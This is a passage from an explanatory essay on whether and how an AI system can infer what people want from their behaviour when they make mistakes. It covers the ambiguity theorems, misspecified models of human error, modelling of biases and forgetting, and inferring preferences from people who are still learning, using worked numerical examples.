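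They leave it to intuition how short is short enough. A reviewer of an earlier draft, whose comments NeurIPS (2018) published, objected that the allowance for these operations could be large, but expected the main claim to hold anyway. The size of the allowance matters because the usual way of turning lengths into probabilities halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. An explanation 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely, even if the two are nearly the same length.

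If two explanations predict the same behaviour, observing more of it doesn't change their relative odds. If a forecaster is a million times more confident in one of them, that confidence comes entirely from the language he chose to write them in, and another reasonable language could lead him to favour the other explanation.

The conjecture has a more serious gap, because the correct explanation could be very long and still be no longer than it needs to be. Ruth's behaviour is extremely complicated, and the shortest way to generate it might be to simulate a woman with wants, beliefs and biases. In that case the habit explanation would contain the correct one, plus a few extra lines to disguise it, and Occam's razor would narrowly favour the correct one.

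Nobody has ruled this out, but it would take some luck. The shortest program for Ruth's behaviour would have to keep her wants and her errors in separate parts, and there is no evolutionary reason for brains to be built that way. Even then, the reversed explanation would be about as short as the correct one. So the results on degenerate and reversed explanations seem to hold for any ordinary programming language, while the claim that simplicity favours degenerate explanations over the correct one is plausible but unproven.

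Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If we also count a program's running time, the habit explanation still does well, because its planner doesn't need to use the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one that treats whatever Ruth does on weekdays as pure habit and whatever she does at weekends as what she wants.

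Another NeurIPS reviewer objected on practical grounds that researchers have long known reward functions are ambiguous, and their methods still perform well enough. The system that learned from millions of drivers' routes is a good example. But such methods work because their designers assumed a planner, usually a noisy-rational one, and, in this example, because most people are fairly competent at driving home.

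### Why modelling mistakes is so hard

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already made a similar argument without the theorems. He asked researchers to imagine having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because real systems have far less data and computing power, and he thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

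He accepts that simple assumptions about error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have many kinds of consequences.

Such tasks are also where we most want an AI system to do better than people. A perfect model of a human city planner would only let the system design cities as well as he does, including his mistakes. To do better, it must distinguish the decisions it should copy from those it should correct. Christiano therefore considers the model of human error the most important part of the method.

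Ordinary machine learning can train a model of behaviour by rewarding accurate predictions, but a model can predict a decision accurately without separating the good part of it from the bad part. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than writing a complete model of their behaviour. People's decisions differ from rational ones by more than a little noise. Even a principled account of what the brain is optimising might give the answer "reproductive success" rather than the things people want.

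He is probably right about a complete model of error, because anyone who had one could predict everything a person does by adding her goals. But a helper may not need a complete model. To help Ruth save, a helper might only need to know that the plans she makes on payday are better than the choices she makes on a Friday night. The safety of using such a partial model depends on how much harm its remaining errors do.

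### Assuming what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, that observation alone can't establish. One example is that people's regrets are usually some evidence of what they want.

Suppose Ruth says she regrets her doughnut. An observer might assume that she would say this 60% of the time if the doughnut was a mistake, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Her remark then multiplies the odds that it was a mistake by six. If he started with even odds, he should now be 86% sure that she would have been better off without it.

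The whole argument depends on the 60% and 10%, and he can't get them by watching her. Ruth's policy already includes everything she would ever say, so her words are just more behaviour. If the habit explanation is right, she talks about regret for the same reason that she buys doughnuts, and we can't learn her values from either. So asking people what they want doesn't avoid the theorem by itself, because we also have to assume that they tend to mean what they say.

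This is not a very demanding assumption, and Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, warns against reading the result as proof that we can't know anything. He gives other undemanding assumptions, such as that people are at least weakly rational, or that they often fail to think of options they have never seen before. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases would be enough for an AI system to start making sense of psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias, which contain a great deal about what people want and how they go wrong.

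In his pessimistic scenario, the system has no clean boundary to find. A person who pays more because of an irrelevant number behaves a lot like a person with an unusual taste. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity, for instance, draw on the same machinery as disgust at rotten food. The system might then sort its training examples correctly but make large errors on new ones. Reading more wouldn't necessarily help, because the system could predict what psychologists write without identifying which of their statements are true. Armstrong doesn't claim to know which scenario is closer to the truth.

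People do this all the time, which is one reason for optimism. If Ruth's friends hear that she spent her savings on meals out again, most of them will probably agree that she slipped up. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about each other that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. An AI system could try to learn these assumptions from people's judgements.

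But agreement doesn't prove that the friends are right, because they may share a prejudice against spending money on restaurants. And if people understand each other partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, as Armstrong suggests, a system built to copy this ability would first have to separate it from everything else in the human brain, which is much like the problem that copying it was meant to solve.

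In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. Ruth gives more weight to the present when she acts than when she forms a considered opinion. If she wants the same things in both cases, the difference must come from bias in one or the other. Comparing them could reduce the number of mistakes a developer has to label by hand. But the comparison shows only that the two disagree, and we still need an assumption about which is less biased. It also misses any bias that affects both equally, such as a false belief that doughnuts are good for her.

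### Looking inside the head

The theorem covers only what a person does, so evidence about how she decides could in principle get round it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player named Alice. She has a full house, which loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds the two remaining tens. Bob is unlikely to hold them, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet.

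She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, having concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain her call.

If Alice were a computer program, we could learn what she wanted by reading her code to see which of two versions she was running. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

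This works only if the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a brain has no labels at all. A neuroscientist who finds that a group of cells is active when Ruth smells sugar has to decide whether the activity represents wanting, expecting or merely noticing. Still, researchers can use such evidence to distinguish between two processes that lead to the same choice, which they can't do from behaviour alone.

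Armstrong later tried to use this kind of structure. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, he proposed starting from simple comparisons, such as "A is better than B", each linked to the mental model the person was using when she made it. A procedure would then combine the comparisons into a single reward function, but this requires further assumptions about how to handle conflicts between them.

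### The economists' version

Economists had reached a similar conclusion a decade earlier. They had traditionally assumed that people choose what is best for them, and treated choices as evidence of well-being. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) pointed out that choices don't reveal well-being even if people are perfectly rational.

Their most extreme example is a woman who would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option. If she has any way of avoiding death, however, she prefers to eat cake and will always choose it. If we let her decide whether to have the option of cake, she will keep it, because that decision is itself a way of avoiding death. So no choice we could offer her would reveal that she would be happier without one.

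Nobody is like this, but there are realistic cases. Someone who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and wish nobody had asked. If Ruth never locks her savings away, she may wrongly expect to resist temptation next month, or she may know that she won't but find it humiliating to need a lock. Either way, she might be happier if the bank imposed one, even though she would never ask for it.

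Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises because the planner could be anything. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) assume the planner is perfectly rational and still can't recover well-being, because people may care about which options they had as well as which one they took. They formally state the assumption needed to recover it, which is that a person gets the same satisfaction from an outcome whatever else was on offer. They think this is close enough to the truth in many of the cases economists study.

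Inferring what people want from their choices is less safe when somebody else will choose for them. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* notes that people may feel guilt, pride or anxiety about making a decision, or find it tiring. Their own choices may reflect these reactions as well as the outcomes they want, so those choices are an imperfect guide to what a helper should choose for them.

Kőszegi and Rabin were more optimistic about learning from mistakes. They proposed identifying a person's mistakes in choices where it is obvious what she wants, then using this knowledge to interpret choices where it is less obvious.

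In one example, a woman bets on coin flips. After seeing three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. If the coin is fair, the bet she takes pays $2.50 less on average. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, but before seeing any flips she chooses the better bet. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely, an error known as the *gambler's fallacy*.

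Now she bets for fruit. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails, and takes one that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails. This would baffle an observer who assumed that the bettor understood coins, because she chose the bet with fewer of each fruit. But if she expects tails, she is in effect choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples, so she likes oranges more. As Kőszegi and Rabin put it, her preferences are "revealed by behavior, even though they are not implemented by behavior".

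A defender of rationality could reply that the gambler enjoys betting on tails after three heads. This repeats the doughnut explanation, in which Ruth wants whatever she does, and no choice can disprove it. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the gambler's fallacy because it lets them predict what the gambler will do in new situations, while the defender has to invent a new taste for each one. That is a good reason for anyone who has seen only some of her choices, but it would not persuade Armstrong and Mindermann's forecaster, who has already seen them all and has nothing left to predict.

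The method also works outside toy examples. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study in which long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a fixed future time. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one. If their present state doesn't affect how much they will value the later dose, at least one group misjudged what it would want.

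Economists have continued in this direction. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a growing body of research that models people's well-being together with whatever leads them to choose unwisely. But this approach needs a fairly uncontroversial starting assumption, such as that a dollar is worth the same after heads as after tails. Such an assumption is much harder to find for Ruth's savings, because people who agree on every fact about her can still disagree about whether a month of dinners with friends is worth more than $300 in the bank.

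## How much damage does a wrong model of human error do, and can the errors be learned?

Anyone who uses people's behaviour to infer what they want has to assume something about their mistakes, and the assumption will always be at least slightly wrong. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed model of behaviour and the true one *misspecification*. Misjudging the amount of noise in people's choices usually does much less harm than overlooking a bias.

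Suppose savings are worth 5 to Ruth and meals out 4, as before, but on the night she is so tempted that she goes out 80% of the time. She regrets it afterwards. An observer who uses the noisy-rational model with β = 1 looks for the gap in value that would make someone go out this often:

gap = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

He concludes that meals out are worth 1.39 more to her than savings, when they are worth 1 less. Watching her for longer won't correct this. The margin of error shrinks from about 1 after 25 nights to about 0.25 after 400, but the estimate stays centred on 1.39.

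Suppose Tom has the same values as Ruth and no present bias, but he chooses carelessly, with a β of 0.4, so he saves on 60% of nights. If the observer again assumes that β is 1, he infers that savings are worth 0.41 more to Tom than meals out. The observer underestimates how strongly Tom prefers saving, but he gets the order right, and more data will make him more confident in that order.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report a general version of this result. If a person really is noisy-rational and the observer knows exactly how often she takes each action, he will rank all her possible policies correctly even if his β is far too high or too low. Ruth's present-bias parameter, by contrast, has to be wrong in only one direction to reverse the answer. (It would be about 0.52 in this example, a much stronger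 bias than the average of 0.90 among the Berkeley students.)

### When a better model guarantees a better answer

If a tiny mistake about how people behave could cause a huge mistake about what they want, improving models of human behaviour would have little point, since none will ever be perfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

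They measure how wrong a model is by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour. This is the extra log loss a forecaster would suffer by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If Ruth goes out on 80% of nights and the model says 60%, the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.09

The discouraging theorem applies to choices along a continuous scale. It shows that for any model and any set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose wants the observer gets badly wrong.

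Suppose Ruth orders curry by turning a dial from 0 (mild) to 1 (hot). She dislikes hot food, and she nearly always behaves as a noisy-rational model of someone with that dislike predicts. But she is ten times as likely as the model predicts to choose a setting in the top thousandth of the dial. She does this at fewer than one meal in a hundred, so the divergence between her behaviour and the model is tiny. If the observer sees only those meals, he will conclude that she loves hot food.

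Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because someone would have to design the quirk to match the observations. Their encouraging theorem rules such quirks out and gives a limit on the damage:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The average is over the datasets that the person might produce. If researchers halve the divergence, the limit on the error halves too.

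The number c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. For any action, the graph of the logarithm of its probability against how much the person values something must bend downwards everywhere, and c is the smallest amount of bend. So an action can't become less likely as the value rises and then more likely again.

There are simple exceptions. If a steakhouse and a vegan café are to the left of a junction and a pizzeria is to the right, people who love meat and people who hate it will both turn left, while those in between will turn right. Hong and colleagues give a similar example in a small maze.

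The theorem holds for the observer who misread Ruth, but its limit on the error is high because the observer's model is badly wrong about her. Given her true values, the noisy-rational model predicts that she will go out on 27% of nights, but she goes out on 80%, a divergence of 0.61. For a single choice between two options, we can take c from the observer's model alone. The bend is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of going out, and it is at least 0.16 over the relevant range. The limit on the squared error is therefore (2/0.16) × 0.61, or about 7.7. The actual squared error is 2.39², or 5.7.

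The limit is also less useful when people are consistent. If someone chooses the same option 99% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, and the limit multiplies the divergence by about 200.

Hong and colleagues also proved upper limits on the divergence for two kinds of bias, short-sightedness and false beliefs about what one's actions will do. Both limits are proportional to the gap between the assumed bias and the true one, but they can be very loose. Short-sightedness depends on the person's *discount factor*, the number by which she multiplies a reward for each step of delay. In a maze with five possible moves and a top reward of 3, mistaking a discount factor of 0.97 for 0.98 gives a limit of 500, although a forecaster who guessed each move at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

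### Tests with simulated and real players

These limits are too loose to show how good a model needs to be, so experiments are more informative. Hong and colleagues first simulated people in small mazes with a distant goal, a nearer but smaller prize, and pools of lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, while the observer assumed they were noisy-rational. Small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal, and these errors grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

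They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to work out where the pad was by watching the spacecraft. Some of the simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others hadn't finished learning the game.

In a test with real people, the researchers recorded ten players and trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, so when the pad was off to one side they often crashed before reaching it. An observer who assumed near-perfect play would misjudge where they were trying to land. The researchers then changed the observer's model of the players in steps, from near-perfect play to the program that imitated them. The observer's estimate of the pad's location improved as the model did, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the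 estimate.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The observer had to infer only one number, and each step mixed in more of the correct model, so the estimate was bound to be right in the end. Psychologists trying to improve a model of human error don't have the correct model to mix in.

### When a tiny mismatch can do great harm

Skalse and Abate reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This is partly because they measure errors differently. They point out that squared distance can be misleading, because two reward functions can be close together and still imply opposite choices. If savings are worth 0.01 more to Ruth than meals out under one function and 0.01 less under the other, the distance between them is tiny, but she should save under the first and eat out under the second. Doubling all her values can produce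 a large distance without changing what she should do.

They therefore compare how two reward functions rank all the policies a person could follow. The distance between the two functions is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

This measure identifies exactly which errors a noisy-rational observer can tolerate. He can tolerate a person's errors if the person behaves as a noisy-rational person with nearly the same ranking would. On nights out, Ruth behaves like a noisy-rational person who values savings at 2.6. That is less than the value of 4 she gets from a meal out, so the observer wrongly concludes that she prefers the meal to the savings.

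They then proved that an observer can't safely ignore even tiny errors in what he knows about a person's behaviour. With β = 1, Ruth would go out on 49.75% of nights if she valued saving 0.01 more than going out, and on 50.25% if she valued it 0.01 less. Someone who slightly misjudges how often she goes out can therefore get her ranking backwards. A person who is nearly indifferent loses little from the wrong choice, but Skalse and Abate show that merely requiring reward functions to contain large numbers doesn't solve the problem. A reward function could give Ruth 100 for whatever she does, plus a tiny preference that decides the ranking.

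The results on discounting are more surprising. Suppose Ruth can walk straight home, which is worth 1 to her, or go through the market, which takes two steps that are each worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. When he sees her walk straight home, one explanation that fits is that the first step through the market is worth 182 to her and the second is worth −200. On his assumption, the whole detour is then worth

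182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0

With her real discount factor, however, those values would make the detour worth 182 − 0.90 × 200, or 2, which is better than going straight home. A helper who used the inferred values with her real discount factor would therefore send her through the market.

If the observer had assumed 0.90 from the start, he might have inferred values of 180 and −200. These would be just as strange but harmless, because they would cancel out whenever he used them. The wrong discount factor makes this ambiguity harmful. Skalse and Abate proved that any mismatch, however small, can do this, because a smaller mismatch only requires larger numbers.

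A false assumption about the effects of a person's actions can do the same. Suppose Ruth is steering a boat on choppy water, and when she steers right, the boat is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. She may enjoy all three movements, with an average value of 1. Or she may dislike going straight right (−1) but love both diagonals (2 each), which gives the same average. An observer who thinks the water is calm will assume she wants to go straight right. If he later steers for her when the water really is calm, he may give her the one movement she dislikes.

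### Which result should we believe?

The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and ask for different guarantees.

| | Hong and colleagues' encouraging theorem | Skalse and Abate's negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Squared distance between the numbers in the reward function | Difference in how the reward functions rank policies |
| Reward functions that fit the data | Exactly one | Often many |
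| Guarantee sought | A small error on average across datasets | A small error for every reward function the person might have |
| Main condition on behaviour | Strong log-concavity | Usually mild, such as that behaviour changes smoothly with values |

Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases more than one reward function fits the data, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues accept both limitations. They also acknowledge that a small error in the reward function can have large consequences in an environment that amplifies it, so their theorem can't guarantee that a helper's actions will be good for the person.

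But half a walk home is very unlikely to be worth 182 to Ruth and the other half −200. If each step must be worth between −10 and 10, a 0.01 mismatch in the discount factor can change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse her preference. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions in this way could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function.

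Neither paper establishes in general how accurate a model of human error has to be. The accuracy needed depends on what else we know about what people could want. The theorem about the doughnut showed that we can't learn this from behaviour alone, but our knowledge doesn't have to be very detailed to rule out the worst mistakes.

### Why biased people can be more revealing

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much an observer loses by ignoring biases and gains by modelling them correctly. They created 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two possible actions. Three situations in each environment carried a reward, and each reward had four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions.

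The people in these environments were simulated. Perfectly rational ones planned far ahead and always took the best action. Others were noisy, short-sighted, averse to losses, too optimistic or pessimistic, wrong about how much they controlled events, or concerned only with the best moment of an experience. The observer saw up to 30 actions and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each reward function.

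Treating biased people as noisy-rational sometimes led to worse inferences about their reward functions than not observing them at all. Giving each of the 64 reward functions an equal probability produces a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.2, and misreading people's behaviour could produce a higher loss. Similarly, the observer who saw three months of Ruth's spending became 95% sure, wrongly, that she preferred meals out. His log loss was 3.0, whereas even odds would have given him 0.69.

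When an observer knew exactly which bias a person had, at least one strength of every bias, except the tested version of loss aversion, made the person's wants easier to infer than if the person had been perfectly rational. Optimists, who overestimated their chances of a good outcome, revealed the most about what they wanted. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

A driving simulation helps to explain this. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, and an observer wants to know how much she cares about keeping up her speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars however much she cares about speed, so he learns nothing. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she is a worse driver, but the observer can learn her preference, because she goes off the road to overtake the car in front if she cares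 a lot about speed and merges if she cares less.

The researchers gave the driver one of four possible preferences about speed. With seven-step planning, the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as guessing (1.386). With three-step planning, it was 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four possibilities down to two.

Noise can be useful for a similar reason. If Ruth always chose what she valued more, her choices would show which option she preferred but not by how much. If she chooses noisily with β = 1, she takes an option worth 1 more than the alternative 73% of the time and one worth 3 more 95% of the time. An observer who knows β and sees enough choices can tell these cases apart.

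An observer may not need to know a person's bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. In one test, an observer did better than with noisy rationality even when he assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. The simulated person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while the observer assumed that she gave gradually less weight to later rewards.

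These simulations don't contradict the proof that a slightly wrong discount factor can be disastrous. The proof is about the worst possible reward function, while the simulations tested typical ones from a set of only 64, none of which had values like 182 or −200.

We should be careful about applying these results to real people. Chan and colleagues simulated people because checking an inference about what a real person wants requires already knowing what she wants. Real people also have several biases at once, including some that researchers haven't identified. The simulations show that we can infer what someone wants despite a bias, but only if we have a fairly good model of that bias.

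### Learning how noisy someone is

The size of β is the simplest thing to learn about a person's errors. The earlier result that β doesn't affect the ranking assumes that the observer knows exactly how often she takes each action. An observer who has seen only a few of her choices and overestimates β will give her slips too much weight as evidence of what she prefers.

Suppose a person values savings 1 more than meals out and has a β of 1. She has an 18% chance of choosing meals out on at least two of three nights. If she does so on exactly two, an observer who knows her β and started with even odds should think she is 2.7 times as likely to prefer meals out as to prefer saving. An observer who assumes that β is 5 will put the ratio at 148.

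Assuming the same β for everything can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Ruth likes Italian food 2 units more than Thai, and Indian food 1 unit more than Thai. She rates the Italian restaurant quickly, with a β of 0.5, but compares the Indian and Thai menus carefully, with a β of 2. An observer who assumes that β is always 1 will infer that she likes Italian food 1 unit more than Thai and Indian food 2 units more. He will wrongly conclude that she prefers Indian food to Italian.

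*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) found that overestimating how rational people are could do serious harm, while fitting the rationality parameter β to each type of feedback led to better inferences. Fitting β helped even when people's errors were systematic, although β can only represent noise. A low β at least stops the observer from drawing strong conclusions from choices he doesn't understand.

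But people's choices depend only on β multiplied by the gap in value, so the observer can't learn β from choices alone. He needs some cases where he already knows how much the person values each option. Even a perfectly fitted β would not have corrected his conclusion about Ruth's savings, because her error was a bias.

### Choosing among known biases

Evans and colleagues tried to infer people's biases and preferences at the same time. Their model treats preferences, beliefs, the strength of temptation and the amount of noise as unknowns, and calculates how well each combination explains what someone did. It allows for both people who foresee their own temptation and people who don't.

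In one example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense whichever place she preferred. It makes sense if she wanted to eat at the café and didn't expect to be tempted on the way. Beth, who has the same preferences but knows her weakness, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

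If Ruth crosses the road to avoid a restaurant where she often eats, this suggests that she regards eating there as a mistake. A list of the places where people ate would leave out this evidence. Other explanations are also possible. Alice might not have known about the nearer branch, and Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model can assign a probability to each explanation.

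The researchers compared the model's conclusions with those of ordinary people. In one experiment, 120 participants saw routes like Alice's or Beth's after learning that the person had gone to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Other participants, who knew nothing about the person's past, were more likely to suggest false beliefs or a preference for one branch over the other. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the model and these participants.

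Agreement was weaker in the earlier example of two doughnut meals and one at the café. Of 50 participants, 54% (±7 percentage points) agreed with the model that the person preferred the café, which is close to an even split. Agreement with ordinary people is also an imperfect test, and Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard is a priority.

The method can also find only the biases that researchers include in it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work. An assistant whose model includes only present bias might instead infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

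### Learning the errors from scratch

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by learning the planner itself, without a list of possible biases. No amount of behaviour alone can separate wants from errors, so they also had to choose what assumptions to make.

They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This lets an observer combine evidence from many tasks, but it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation of her behaviour. So they also assumed either that the person comes fairly close to getting what she wants, or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

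In the second option, researchers first train a neural network on tasks with known rewards to predict the person's choices, including mistakes, from those rewards. They then freeze the network and give it a task with unknown rewards, adjusting their estimate of the rewards until the network's output matches what the person did.

They tested this on simulated people in simple mazes, some of whom gave in to nearby temptations, misjudged risks or looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of human error did better, even when the observer already knew the rewards for some tasks.

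Better neural networks might reduce these errors, as Shah and colleagues expected, so the result doesn't rule out the approach. The approach's assumptions are a more lasting problem. Researchers can find out how Ruth plans in a game where she earns points, because they know what the points are worth, but she may plan her savings quite differently. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The gambler who bet first for dollars and then for fruit was a favourable case, because her mistaken belief about coins carried over from the first bet to the second.

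### People who forget

Errors may be easier to learn about if we have a good idea of what causes them. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model people whose mistakes come from imperfect memory. Someone looking for a lost phone may search several unlikely places because she misremembers where she last used it. Her search is sensible given what she remembers, but looks irrational to someone who knows where she left it.

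In the model, a person's memories can fade or change. She uses Bayes' rule to infer what is probably true from her current memories, then chooses with some randomness among the actions that seem best. The observer knows how the environment works and how memory fades in general, but not how quickly hers fades.

To find out, he starts with many guesses about how fast she forgets. For each guess, he simulates many versions of what she might currently remember. Each time she acts, he gives more weight to the guesses that made the action likely. As he watches, he can estimate both how fast she forgets and what she currently believes.

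The researchers tested the method on simulated people in a T-shaped maze. Each person sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor, and must remember the object to know which way to turn at the end. The observer could accurately estimate how forgetful a person was after watching fewer than 100 steps. A simulated assistant could then learn when to give the person a small reminder and when to tell them directly which way to go.

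This is useful for helping someone whose goal is obvious, but the method doesn't infer her goal, because it assumes the observer already knows it. If Ruth goes back to a bad restaurant, an observer who knows that she cares only about the food can infer that she has forgotten her last meal there. An observer who knows that she has an excellent memory can infer that she goes for some other reason, such as the company. If he knows neither, he can't tell from a single visit which explanation is right. The method also assumes that her rate of forgetting stays the same while he watches, but many human errors change with practice.

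## Can preferences be inferred from someone who is still learning?

Ruth has just joined a film-streaming service and doesn't yet know which kinds of film she likes. In her first month she watches five comedies, five documentaries and five thrillers, and decides she likes thrillers best. A recommendation system that assumes she chose films the same way all month will infer that she likes all three equally. It may also infer that she dislikes horror films, although she hasn't tried one.

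Most methods for inferring what a person wants assume that her policy stays the same while she is observed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues drop this assumption. Their observer sees what a learner chooses but never how much she enjoys it, and has to keep estimating her values as she learns.

### Two kinds of learner

The observer still has to assume something about how she learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two possibilities.

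Regret is the shortfall from the best possible total. A *no-regret learner* can choose by any method, as long as her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices. Suppose every film is worth between 0 and 1 to Ruth, and her total regret after T films is at most f(T) = √T. Her total regret is then at most 10 after 100 films, or 0.1 a film, and at most 100 after 10,000 films, or 0.01 a film.

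A *converging noisy-rational learner* applies the noisy-rational formula, with a fixed β, to her current estimates of how good the options are. These estimates may be wrong at first, but her average error shrinks towards zero.

A converging learner always has some chance of choosing a worse option. If β = 1, she will pick a comedy over a thriller 27% of the time, even when she knows that the thriller is worth 1 more to her. She therefore chooses worse than a no-regret learner, but an observer can learn more from her choices.

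### Copying her last choice

If Ruth is a no-regret learner, an observer can do well just by predicting that she most wants whatever she chose last. To score this method, imagine a helper who picks a film for her each evening by copying the genre she picked the evening before. He makes exactly her mistakes, one evening late. On the first evening he has nothing to copy, so he may lose up to 1. His total shortfall is therefore at most

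1 + f(T)

With T = 10,000 and f(T) = 100, that comes to 101, or about 0.01 per film. In a task with many situations, such as a board game, he can copy what she did the last time she was in the same situation, but he then risks one bad guess per situation instead of one overall.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the helper can't be sure of doing better than Ruth. He also estimates her values crudely, assigning 1 to her last choice and 0 to everything else. That is very close to explaining the doughnut by saying that she wants whatever she does. His method is safe here only because we have assumed that she will end up choosing well. If she keeps overspending every month, she isn't a no-regret learner, and a helper who copies her will overspend too.

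### Why her other preferences stay hidden

Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to Ruth. She tries ten comedies and ten documentaries, then watches only thrillers. Comedies might be worth 0.9 and documentaries 0.1, or the other way round. Either way, her total regret is 10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10, which is well within the limit of 100 for 10,000 films.

Her choices are the same in both cases, so the observer cannot tell them apart. Whatever value he gives to comedies, he will be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of the two cases, and watching her choose more thrillers won't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that no method can guarantee learning more about every no-regret learner than which option is best. Their proof uses an even simpler learner, who picks the best option immediately and never tries anything else.

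This matters when the best option becomes unavailable. If the service loses its thrillers, the observer cannot tell whether to recommend comedies or documentaries.

Some no-regret learners reveal more, however. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that an observer who knows a learner's exact method can use the time at which she gives up on each option to estimate how much worse it is than the best. One such method is to try every option in turn and drop an option once its average is clearly below the best. She will quickly drop a genre she hates, but take much longer to drop one she likes nearly as much as thrillers. In a standard version of this method with 10,000 choices, dropping a genre after 300 films implies that it is worth about 0.50 less than the best one, while dropping it after 1,200 films implies a gap of about 0.25.

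A person can find out that she dislikes a genre without watching 300 films, but computer scientists designed these methods for machines that have to be almost certain before ruling anything out. Guo and colleagues tested their estimates on simulated learners. They also proved that the error generally can't shrink faster than the square root of the number of times the learner tries an option. To halve the error about comedies, an observer therefore has to wait until the learner has watched four times as many.

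### Averaging all her choices

The observer can learn more from a converging noisy-rational learner, because she keeps choosing every option from time to time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that he work out what share of her choices went to each option, then treat these shares as if they came from the noisy-rational formula:

value of an option = (1/β) × ln(its share of her choices) + a constant

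The constant is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Suppose β = 1 and thrillers are worth 1 more to Ruth than comedies, but for her first 100 films she thinks they are equally good. She then learns the truth and chooses thrillers 73% of the time. Ignoring random variation in her choices, the observer's estimate improves as follows.

| Films watched | Share that were thrillers | Inferred gap in value |
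|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 200 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 73% | 0.99 |

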